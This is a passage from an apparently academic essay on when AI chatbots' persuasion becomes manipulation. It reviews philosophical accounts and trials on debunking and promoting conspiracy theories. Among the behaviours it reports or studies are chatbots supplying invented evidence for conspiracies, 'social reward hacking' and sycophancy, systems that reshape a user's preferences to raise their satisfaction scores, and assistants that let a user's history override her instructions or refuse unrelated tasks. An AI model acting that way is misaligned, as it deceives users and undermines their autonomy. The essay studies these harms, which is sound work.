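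Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone means it to be hidden, so their definition leaves out a habit of flattery that a model picked up in training. Klenk separates manipulating from being manipulated. In his 2022 chapter, he counts a person's behaviour as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused it. A user could then have a complaint even if nobody set out to manipulate her. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, add that victims of online manipulation often cannot tell who was responsible, or whether it makes sense to ask.

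### Between convincing and manipulating

Discourse ethics, associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, starts from the idea that anyone who seriously asserts something invites the listener to ask whether it is true, whether the speaker means it and whether it is appropriate to say. In an ideal discussion, there is "no force except that of the better argument" (Habermas, quoted in El-Sayed and colleagues).

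Andreas Spahn, a philosopher of technology, applied this view to persuasive technology in 2012. He placed persuasion between convincing and manipulating. Someone trying to convince offers reasons and accepts that the listener may reject them or change the speaker's mind. A manipulator treats the listener as something to steer. A persuader, like a manipulator, has a result in mind, but still treats the listener as someone who can answer back.

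Unlike a seat-belt alarm, a chatbot can answer a user who asks why she should do what it suggests, which should bring its influence closer to convincing her with reasons. If it brings up a course, for example, she can ask why, who profits from it and what the alternatives are. But the answers only help if they are honest and accurate. An operator can instruct the chatbot to avoid such questions, and a model may give a plausible but wrong explanation of its own wording.

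### Three kinds of tailoring

The table applies the accounts to three kinds of tailoring, assuming that everything the chatbot says is true.

| Account | Same argument in simpler words | Argument matched to the user's values | Appeal timed to a lonely evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Acceptable, because people expect speakers to do this | Manipulative if she takes a selected argument for a general answer | Manipulative unless she knows why it came then |
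| Faulty states of mind | Acceptable unless the short version misleads | Acceptable if the argument gets no more weight than it deserves | Manipulative if loneliness makes the offer look better than it is |
| Indifference to reasons | Acceptable if it helps her see the reasons | Manipulative if the operator chose it only because it sells | Manipulative if the operator chose the hour because she resists less |
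| Discourse ethics | Often required, because she has to understand a claim to question it | Acceptable if she can ask about other arguments and get an honest answer | Manipulative if it depends on her being too tired to ask |

On this view, simpler wording is the least problematic kind of adaptation. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that presenting sound arguments in jargon the listener cannot follow is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion. A chatbot that explains a mortgage to a first-time buyer in plain words is doing what it should, as long as it does not leave out the early repayment charge.

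The accounts disagree about matching arguments to a person's values. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation as such. They think rational persuasion can include giving arguments for flying less to someone who wants to cut her carbon footprint. Susser and colleagues are more suspicious. They judge that Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm, engaged in manipulative practices when it framed messages to suit what each voter was inclined to accept, partly because voters were unlikely to know that the advertisements were tailored to them.

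A chatbot might respond to a thrifty user's question about home insulation by talking about heating bills. This is acceptable on Noggle's account if the savings are real, but on Klenk's it also matters why the chatbot mentioned them. Testing the chatbot on a house where insulation would take forty years to pay for itself could show why. If it still talks to thrifty users about money, and tells them the savings are poor, it is treating thrift as a reason, whereas switching to the climate or to cosiness would show that it is using whatever is likely to persuade them.

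The accounts mostly agree about the lonely evening, as long as the timing is secret. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber's app urges drivers to keep working when they try to log off. They do not count this as manipulation, because drivers can see what the app is doing. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for days when a driver's bills were due. Botes (2022), in *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior*, likewise objects to targeting people when they are most vulnerable and least able to decide well.

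Suppose instead that the chatbot is open about its timing and writes, "I'm suggesting this now because evenings are when you feel most alone." On the hidden-influence account, this removes the manipulation entirely or almost entirely. On Klenk's account, the message is still manipulative if the operator picked the hour because lonely people buy more. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the user's loneliness misleads her. If she would still want the weekly group on a cheerful morning, her loneliness may simply have reminded her of something she needs. Klenk's account is the most convincing here, because telling the user that the suggestion was timed for when she is weakest does not make her less vulnerable.

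### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Most of these examples end in an action, such as taking a drink or cancelling a trip. Influence on beliefs raises a separate concern, because someone can be led to a true belief by bad means. Klenk's 2022 chapter uses the example of Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Even if she had been unfaithful, Othello could have complained about how he came to believe it.

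Persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning can also leave them unable to adapt advice when their circumstances change. For example, a chatbot might persuade two people with insomnia to stop napping, which is good advice for both. It explains to the first that a long nap uses up some of the sleepiness she needs at bedtime. It tells the second that ambitious people don't nap, because his persuasion profile shows that he responds to appeals to ambition. Later, both start working nights. She can work out that a nap before a shift might now help, but he can't, because he never learned what was wrong with napping. He may even cling to the belief, since giving it up would feel like admitting that he lacks ambition.

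Plato made a similar point in the *Meno*. A guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way, but people tend to lose true opinions unless they understand the reasons for them. Opinions held without reasons can also be hard to give up once they are no longer true. It is harder for a customer to give up a belief than to return a sleep course when she has forgotten where the belief came from and has built other beliefs on it.

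An experiment that only measures how far opinions moved would give the two nappers the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people why they hold their new belief, or give them new information and see whether they respond sensibly.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion by AI. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, while process harm is damage to her ability to decide for herself, caused by the way the system influenced her.

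Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without any process harm. For example, someone might give a carer good reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, even when things turn out well. Tailoring can make manipulation more effective. A chatbot that knows a user is prone to anxiety has a better chance of frightening her into doing something.

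El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because AI companies' rules mostly deal with outcomes, such as self-harm. Those rules work in clear cases, but a company may not know whether advice to count calories will help a user reach a healthy weight or endanger one who is already underweight. It can more easily check whether its chatbot uses threats, false authority or guilt. Manipulation also tends to produce bad outcomes, since people make worse choices when someone has interfered with their judgement.

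The distinction also means that measuring a chatbot's persuasive power cannot by itself settle whether its influence is acceptable. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, argue that a highly effective technology might be perfectly acceptable, while another might do harm even if it fails to influence people as its designers promised. A chatbot that times its sales pitch for evenings when users are lonely treats them badly even if it sells nothing, just as a burglar does wrong by breaking in even if he finds nothing to steal. The amount of harm, though, surely depends in part on whether the influence works.

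### Objections

Good speakers adapt to their listeners, and none of these philosophers wants to ban tailoring. A harder objection is that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, or at least put one figure first, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear about survival. A chatbot also has to put one argument first. If it cannot avoid steering people, it is hard to see why steering them on purpose is worse.

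The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and cannot help bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this push. Similarly, the fact that a chatbot must start with something does not entitle its operator to start with whatever the user is least able to resist.

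Another objection is that people rarely reason things through. They trust a pharmacist about a dose and choose the restaurant with a queue outside. Few beliefs would meet a standard that required people to examine the evidence themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that intuition and simple rules of thumb can beat careful analysis when much is uncertain.

Susser and colleagues can accept all of this, because they ask only that people be able to give rough reasons for what they do, and stand behind them. "She is trained, and she gains nothing by lying to me" is a good reason to trust a pharmacist, unless she secretly earns a commission. So it is fine to rely on a shortcut where it is reliable, but manipulators use shortcuts where they mislead. Likewise, under the definition that El-Sayed and colleagues give, a chatbot's message that uses a bias or rule of thumb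 is manipulative only if it is also likely to damage the person's decision-making.

The most damaging objection, made by some philosophers, is that a speaker can persuade people using only genuine reasons and still wrong them. For instance, a candidate might talk about jobs in one district and civil rights in another, and hide from each audience the policy that would lose its votes. Or someone who knows a shop is shut today might list true facts that suggest it is open, such as its usual hours. A chatbot could similarly promote a worthless supplement by citing only the few real studies that favour it.

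Defenders of the second view can reply that these cases are manipulation because the speaker hides the selection of reasons, causes a false belief, or does not care whether the listener sees the reasons that matter. Defenders must then accept that giving someone reasons can be manipulative, but they can still hold their view.

This view does not work for cases in which the speaker has no business persuading at all. Suppose a woman has just found out that she is pregnant and has not decided whether to continue the pregnancy. She asks a chatbot what helps with nausea. It answers, then gives well-chosen arguments for one decision. It hides nothing, says nothing misleading and appeals only to her reason. It has still intruded, because she had not asked and had barely begun to think about the decision. A close friend might be entitled to raise the subject, but a stranger would not be, and remembering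 her medical history does not make a chatbot a friend.

Influence can work through someone's reasoning and still be unacceptable. The view is more plausible as a minimum requirement, with operators also having to limit which subjects their chatbots raise uninvited. If a user asks for arguments about her decision, the chatbot should give her the strongest ones on each side.

### The sleep course on this view

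The woman who bought the sleep course knew that the chatbot was recommending it, but not that the seller ran the chatbot. After three weeks of ordinary advice, she had good reason to assume that the recommendation was more of the same. Like the smoker looking at the alcohol lobby's photographs, she saw the message without knowing its purpose. A line in the terms of service does little to correct her assumption, so the sale was manipulative by Susser and colleagues' account.

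Noggle's account supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Every sentence the chatbot wrote was true, but it left out the free guides and the doctor, which probably made the course seem more necessary than it was. Her worry about work at that hour may also have made the course feel more urgent than the facts justified. If the course was her best option and she would have wanted it just as much the next day, she made no mistake and Noggle would have little to object to.

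For Klenk, what matters is how the chatbot came to bring up her job and her loneliness. Both were relevant, since better sleep can help at work and the weekly group might bring her company. But a doctor's appointment and a free guide were also relevant, and the chatbot mentioned neither, which suggests that it didn't choose its points for their relevance.

The accounts disagree about the version corrected to satisfy the design rules, which names the seller but still makes its offer after the user has had a bad night. Susser and colleagues would find little hidden in it if she also knew why the offer came when it did. Klenk would still object if the operator had found that tired people buy more and timed the offer accordingly. The operator could meet his objection by having the chatbot help her with the bad night when she writes and offer the course the following afternoon.

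On this view, the original sale wronged her even if the course cured her insomnia, because someone else had largely made the decision for her.

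## Third view: what counts is whether people end up better informed and better off

On the third view, an attempt to influence someone should be judged by whether it leaves them with more accurate beliefs and a better life than they would otherwise have had. This is a form of consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which an action's rightness depends on its consequences. If the sleep course worked and the woman who bought it now sleeps seven hours a night, it may seem odd to insist that the chatbot wronged her.

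This view makes most sense when applied to an operator's whole policy, because a single good result may be luck. If a chatbot frightens a thousand users into seeing a doctor, the operator has to count both the ten who may discover an illness early and the hundreds who may worry needlessly for weeks.

### The cost of holding back

The best argument for this view is that refusing to persuade can also do harm. A man with type 1 diabetes might tell a chatbot that insulin is a racket and that he plans to stop taking it. Without insulin he will die. A chatbot that only lists the opinions on each side fails him, even though it avoids manipulating him. If it can find out why he distrusts insulin and address his reasons, it surely should. Other people may be at risk too, as when a parent refuses a measles vaccine for a child, who then infects a baby too young to be vaccinated.

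Some people also want to be persuaded. A smoker who has failed to quit four times already knows about lung cancer, so neutral information would be of little use to him. He wants encouragement, and perhaps someone to talk him out of the cigarette he is about to light.

The argument depends on whether a chatbot can change a firmly held belief or a habit. Many psychologists doubted that evidence could do much to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, because they thought people held these beliefs to meet needs such as feeling in control or belonging to a group.

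### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

The researchers asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that the summary was true. The researchers then put each person's theory, stated reasons and rating into the chatbot's instructions and told it to argue against the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the same model about an unrelated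 topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group, whose members discussed their theories, than in the control group (1.15 SD). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (0.79 SD). In both experiments, the treatment group's belief fell by about a fifth. After the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers questioned people from that experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading.

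The effect was weaker among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, and the low end of the margin of error was close to zero.

These figures come from the paper as first published. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The drop is still about 20% and is still present after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*,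 the political scientist Brendan Nyhan has also reproduced the results with his students in two independent experiments.

### Later trials

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations work by removing possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect survived when they presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, or told the model to inform people rather than persuade them. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or arguments.

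Here the second and third views support the same conversation, because the chatbot improved people's beliefs mainly by giving them reasons.

Other trials have applied the method to different conspiracy theories. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested it on beliefs that have fed prejudice for centuries. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on new theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. In both cases, belief fell by about seven points (just under 0.4 SD) more than in a control group.

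The effects in the original experiments now look like the high end of the range. The AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review of randomised trials, put the average reduction in belief at 0.45 SD over nine trials in its November 2026 release, as cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. That is a large effect for a conversation of a few minutes. If beliefs follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the middle of a group of believers to below about two-thirds of them.

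It is less clear whether this would happen outside a study. The participants were mostly people who answer online surveys for money, and few committed believers are likely to seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the 2024 transcripts for *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some thought the chatbot was naive, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues want researchers to check whether a failed attempt strengthens the belief, a harm that can be missed when results are averaged.

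### When the user chooses the goal

An exercise coach is easier to defend, because people who use one have usually decided they want to move more. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three coaching chatbots on WhatsApp that differed only in how much empathy they showed. Each chatbot first asked users about their lives and what kept them from exercising, then agreed on a plan with them. It sent a reminder every two days and used summaries of earlier sessions to choose what to talk about. Thirteen people tried the different versions over six weeks.

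Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with a larger average increase in daily steps and faster growth in people's intention to follow the advice.

With 13 people, these results are only suggestive. Some participants dropped out, and the fewest dropped out among those who started with the most empathetic version, but in groups this small, one or two people leaving could produce that pattern. The trial also didn't compare the chatbots with having no coach. Li and colleagues cite better evidence that coaching works, from a review of 19 trials of older, simpler chatbots. Those chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day, or seven or eight minutes of walking.

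If the finding about empathy holds up, the second and third views lead to different judgments. A person who walks more because of a chatbot's warmth that she barely noticed has not been given a better reason to walk. Someone who judges by results will not mind, since the walker is healthier and wanted to be. That seems right to me only because she wanted to be healthier. The same unnoticed warmth would be much harder to defend if it served a goal she had never chosen.

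### The same method in the other direction

A chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief might also talk them into one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for the first three experiments. Its last column gives the share of checkable claims that an AI fact-checker rated false when the chatbot argued for the theory.

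| Chatbot | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot spread false beliefs about as well as it corrected them. People rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered that figure to 10%. Such corrections generally left people less convinced than they had been at the start, but outside an experiment nobody is obliged to provide them.

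Accurate persuasion had some advantages over misleading persuasion. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds but barely affected its ability to correct them. In the fourth experiment, a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

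But accuracy is not a complete defence. The chatbot told to use accurate arguments still raised belief a little, and Costello and colleagues think it did so partly by choosing suspicious-looking facts and leaving out their context. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that pushing a model to be more persuasive can also make it less accurate.

These results do not refute the third view, which firmly condemns spreading falsehoods. But they show that a chatbot's success in changing minds is no evidence that it is right. Users cannot rely on weak arguments to reveal a dishonest operator, so anyone who holds this view needs some check on the operator besides the user's own judgement.

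### Who decides what is true or good?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their agreement. A chatbot designed to improve people's beliefs and habits can be called paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement.

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against whatever theory a participant named. About 1.2% of participants named one that is plainly true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, which is reassuring, but there were too few of them to conclude much more. The instruction was still wrong for those people, and a company that applied it to millions of users would be arguing against true beliefs that many of them hold.

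Companies may also have their own reasons for calling something false. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal in *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that debunking chatbots were coming to X and Facebook. He also warned that a chatbot might have instructions not to be entirely accurate or neutral.

For factual questions, defenders have a fairly good answer. An operator can limit corrections to claims where the evidence is strong, let the model concede what is true, and give users sources they can check. It can also tell the model to inform people rather than persuade them, which worked about as well in *Just the Facts*. The model still supplied counterarguments, so this approach isn't perfectly neutral, but it allows more for the possibility that the user is right.

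The objection is stronger when it concerns how people live. Suppose a retired man drinks two glasses of wine every evening, knowing the risks and thinking the pleasure is worth them. A chatbot might talk him into stopping and add some months to his life, but it would not be correcting a factual mistake. Calling him better off assumes that he ought to value those months more than the wine.

Defenders can meet this case by narrowing the view so that a chatbot should persuade people only towards goals they have endorsed. It would then help the smoker who asked for help and leave the wine drinker alone. Fogg's calorie counter also fits the narrower view, since the intention comes from the person being persuaded.

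The proposal works only if the goals are specific. A goal like "be healthier" is so broad that an operator could use it to justify selling a user almost anything. People also change their minds, so a chatbot that remembers a user's goals should occasionally ask whether she still wants to, say, lose weight, and drop the subject if she doesn't. A goal is also a poor guide if the chatbot talked her into it.

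Endorsement is a less useful test when someone holds a dangerous false belief. The man who distrusts insulin has not asked anyone to change his mind. He presumably wants to stay alive, and a chatbot can base its argument on that. But nearly everyone also wants to believe what is true, and if that wish counts as endorsement, an operator may argue with anyone about anything. A better rule for beliefs is that the chatbot should correct a serious error openly, with evidence, when the user raises it or is about to act on it. This rule allows some uninvited persuasion, which the danger to the user justifies.

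### Does a good result excuse a hidden method?

If only results matter, a hidden method is acceptable whenever it produces a better result than an open one. Defenders of this view usually answer that hidden methods seldom do. In the original conspiracy experiments, participants knew they were talking to an AI but thought it was neutral. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the effect held up, so the secrecy had not been necessary.

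That may not be true of every subject. In the experiment described earlier, telling participants the chatbot's aim and instructions, and that it had been ordered to conceal the aim, roughly halved its effect on their policy views. Subjects may differ partly because claims about what happened on a particular day are easier to check than claims about what a government should do.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, people whose chatbot argued covertly rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, by a little over 0.1 SD on each measure. If users learn that chatbots secretly steer them, they may also stop listening to a chatbot that gives correct advice about insulin.

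These are good practical reasons for openness, but they depend on the facts. If a hidden method worked better and nobody ever found out, someone who judged only by results would have to approve of it. Defenders of the third view can avoid this conclusion by counting control over one's own mind as part of being well off. But they then need the second view, or something close to it, to say when a person has lost that control.

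### The sleep course judged by its results

Even if the woman now sleeps well, that would not be enough to justify the sale, because she might have slept just as well with the free guides. A fair assessment would compare buyers of the course with similar users whom the chatbot had told about the guides and a doctor. It would also count buyers who never finished the course, and those who put off treatment for a medical condition because they were waiting for the course to work.

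The operator has apparently done none of this. It knows that the course helps some of the people who finish it, but that is weak evidence about everyone the chatbot persuades to buy it. The operator also cannot appeal to her own goal, because asking for help with sleeping does not mean she agreed to be steered towards the option that earned the company money.

She was also less well informed than she would have been after an honest answer, because she did not know about the guides or who was selling the course. So the sale fails the first half of the test, and nobody knows whether it left her better off. But if a proper trial showed that the course worked far better than the alternatives, and that people bought it only when the chatbot did not say who was selling it, this view would tend to allow the omission.

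## Fourth view: the whole relationship must be judged, not the single message

On the fourth view, we should judge a chatbot's influence by how it treats a person over weeks or months. Similarly, a man who forgets his wife's birthday once is forgetful, but he is treating her badly if he forgets it every year after she has told him that it hurts her, even though the latest lapse is no worse than the first.

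*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) argues that developers mostly check whether a chatbot's answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and overlook how it treats someone over a series of interactions. Some bad treatment is visible in a single message, as when a fitness app writes, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" Other harms build up over time. A user may shrug off one dismissive reply, but if the chatbot keeps making the same mistake after she has corrected it, her wellbeing or self-image can suffer. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024) adds that even a pleasant message can lose its appeal when it is repeated.

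Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery propose respect as the standard. A chatbot should support a user's sense that she makes her own choices, that she is capable, and that her thoughts and experiences matter. For example, it should let her question its suggestions and wait for her to ask before giving extra help. It should also remember which subjects are painful for her, and apologize only if it will do better. Checking those last two duties requires looking beyond a single conversation.

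### Social bonds and persuasive power

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why a user may come to feel that she has a relationship with a chatbot. In close human relationships, each person's behaviour commonly affects the other, neither is replaceable, and what happened before shapes what happens next. Memory and tailoring can give a user the impression of all three. For example, a chatbot that has a month of conversations about her insomnia in memory is harder to replace than one she has just opened.

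This matters for persuasion because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. Kirk and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen unintentionally, as with sycophancy. They also suspect that studies of single conversations underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be within a lasting relationship.

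Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, had already forecast that ongoing relationships would make AI systems more persuasive. They imagined a user asking a virtual partner what to have for dinner, and the partner naming a restaurant that had paid for the mention. The partner might also ask what the user thought of an election debate, then steer the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. When they wrote, the companion chatbot Replika had no long-term memory, but they expected future products to add it. They also gave reasons why AI might be less persuasive than people, such as its lack of body language and people's distrust of new technology. They argued about what could happen and didn't measure the effect of a relationship.

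### What the other views assume about time

The first three views can all account for a long relationship, but many of their rules and tests rely on one or more of six single-session assumptions.

One assumption is that consent given once covers later sessions. The design rules allowed a chatbot to leave its techniques unexplained if a smoker had agreed to this in advance. Six months later, the same chatbot may be using those techniques to change his diet. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how permissions that users give for one purpose can gradually extend to others. For long studies, *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends dynamic consent, which lets participants change what data they share as the study goes on. An operator could likewise ask users from time to time whether they still agree to be persuaded, and about what.

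Rules on disclosure often assume that a user remembers what she was told once. A user who reads in the first week that the operator sells courses may not be thinking about it when she talks to the chatbot late at night three weeks later. Even people who remember a fact may not act on it. Joseph Weizenbaum built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and presumably knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

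A chatbot may also draw on old conversations, not just on what the user has told it today. The user may then be unable to tell why it raised a subject, which makes its influence harder to question. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that ChatGPT addressed some users by first names it had inferred from earlier interactions, even when they had switched memory off. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public complaints about assistants that let a user's history interfere with the current request. In one, the assistant cited a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly when it refused an unrelated technical task.

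Another assumption is that users stay as watchful as they were at first. They may not be very watchful even then, since few participants in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues noticed that the chatbot was steering them. Good service can make people less careful. Alberts and colleagues point out that a user is more likely to believe a false statement from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. Burtell and Woodside say something similar about boasts such as "the best product ever". US regulators let advertisers make them, presumably because customers recognise them as sales talk, but customers might take them more seriously from an assistant they trust. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, suggests that a loss of autonomy in a short encounter can often be reversed, but changes over long use can go unnoticed until someone relies on the robot too much.

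Judging effects one message at a time can also hide a pattern. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. This might only mean that she is curious about the subject if it happens in a single conversation, but it might mean that she is in trouble if it happens over ten weekly conversations. They add that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than persuasion within one. A chatbot could mention one accurate criticism of a politician each week and never criticize his rival, without any single answer looking unfair.

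The sixth assumption, that the user's preferences stay fixed, raises a larger problem, discussed below after a closer look at how small effects might add up.

### A model of small effects that add up

Suppose each conversation shifts a belief by an amount *s*, and a share *r* of any accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After the first conversation, the total shift is *s*. By the second, *rs* remains and the conversation adds another *s*, so the total is *s* + *rs*. After the third, it is *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s*. If *r* is less than 1, each extra term is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches *s*/(1 − *r*).

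The table uses a shift of 0.03 SD per conversation, which is too small for most studies to detect.

| Number of conversations | Total if half survives (*r* = 0.5) | Total if nine-tenths survives (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 5 | 0.06 SD | 0.12 SD |
| 10 | 0.06 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 30 | 0.06 SD | 0.29 SD |
| Limit | 0.06 SD | 0.30 SD |

The total stops growing when as much fades between conversations as each one adds. If each conversation adds 0.03 SD and a tenth of the total fades before the next one, the total levels off at 0.30 SD.

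In this model, a single-session study could report the same 0.03 SD for two chatbots whose long-run effects differ fivefold. The model doesn't estimate *s* or *r* for any real chatbot, and either could change over time. The shift per conversation might grow as the user comes to trust the chatbot, or shrink as she tires of its arguments. The share that survives probably depends on how often she uses it and whom else she talks to. The eight-week field experiment on basic income found only a tiny total shift, which is a reason not to assume that small effects always build up.

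### Preferences that change under influence

On the narrower version of the third view, a chatbot should persuade people only towards goals they have endorsed. But using a chatbot can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that randomly assigned participants to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or with another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The researchers had told the AI to be supportive, not to promote itself.

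Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person an AI system should serve. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and feels fine about it. That outcome would have horrified her earlier self.

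In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. After three exposures, the total is +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist, although he never wanted to become one.

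Always serving the earlier self would protect Bob, but it could keep other people from changing in ways that would be good for them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves Charlie's present preferences. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry, citing the philosopher L. A. Paul on experiences that transform what a person values. An assistant that ties someone to her present values may make her less likely to have such experiences.

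Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Every method either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also note that bad influence cannot be identified from the mathematics alone. The scores could be the same if Bob learned to love opera instead of conspiracy theories, but few people would object to the opera.

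Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they do it. One limit is on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Another test is whether the person, looking back, still endorses the change. This test is weak by itself because it relies on the preferences the person ends up with. Someone converted to a new belief, for example, would endorse the conversion. Asking people in advance would also help. If the person would have objected beforehand and the operator profits from the change, the operator should have to justify it.

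A chatbot can also give too much weight to who a user seemed to be before. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in", meaning that an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override her current instruction without her permission. Sycophancy is the opposite error, because it gives too much weight to what she says now. Yang tested the effect of lock-in with 360 people. In one condition, the user's instructions called for a cancellation letter, but the assistant wrote one that only suspended the arrangement. Three-quarters of participants sent the substitute, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel.

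A chatbot should therefore use what a user has told it before to question her choice, not overrule it. If she once said that she wanted to save money and now wants an expensive holiday, the chatbot can remind her of that goal and then help her book the trip. Alice's case differs because she asked the assistant in advance to refuse her. It should honour that request, but she must be able to withdraw it, perhaps with a day's delay so that she can't cancel it on a passing craving.

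### Objections to the relational view

Some people will object that software cannot be a party to a relationship because it has no feelings for the user and cannot respect her. Alberts and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which holds that robots can be respectful or disrespectful only by revealing the attitudes of the people behind them. They reply that designers cannot fully control what a language model writes, and that users may feel disrespected whatever anyone intended. Kirk and colleagues likewise say that the user's perception of a relationship matters most, whether or not the AI feels anything.

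The user's perception of the relationship cannot be the only standard, because a flattering chatbot may make her feel respected while it misleads her. But she also has a relationship with the operator, which decides what the chatbot remembers and what it sells. The operator has duties to her whether or not the chatbot has a mind, so the objection does not apply to this relationship.

The objection about privacy is more serious. To judge what happens over months, someone has to keep months of data, and the same record could help an operator find a user's weak points. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists profiling and loss of privacy among the risks of personalised models. Respect for a user is a reason both to keep such data and to limit it, since forgetting something painful she has confided can hurt her, while constant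 watching can make her feel like an object.

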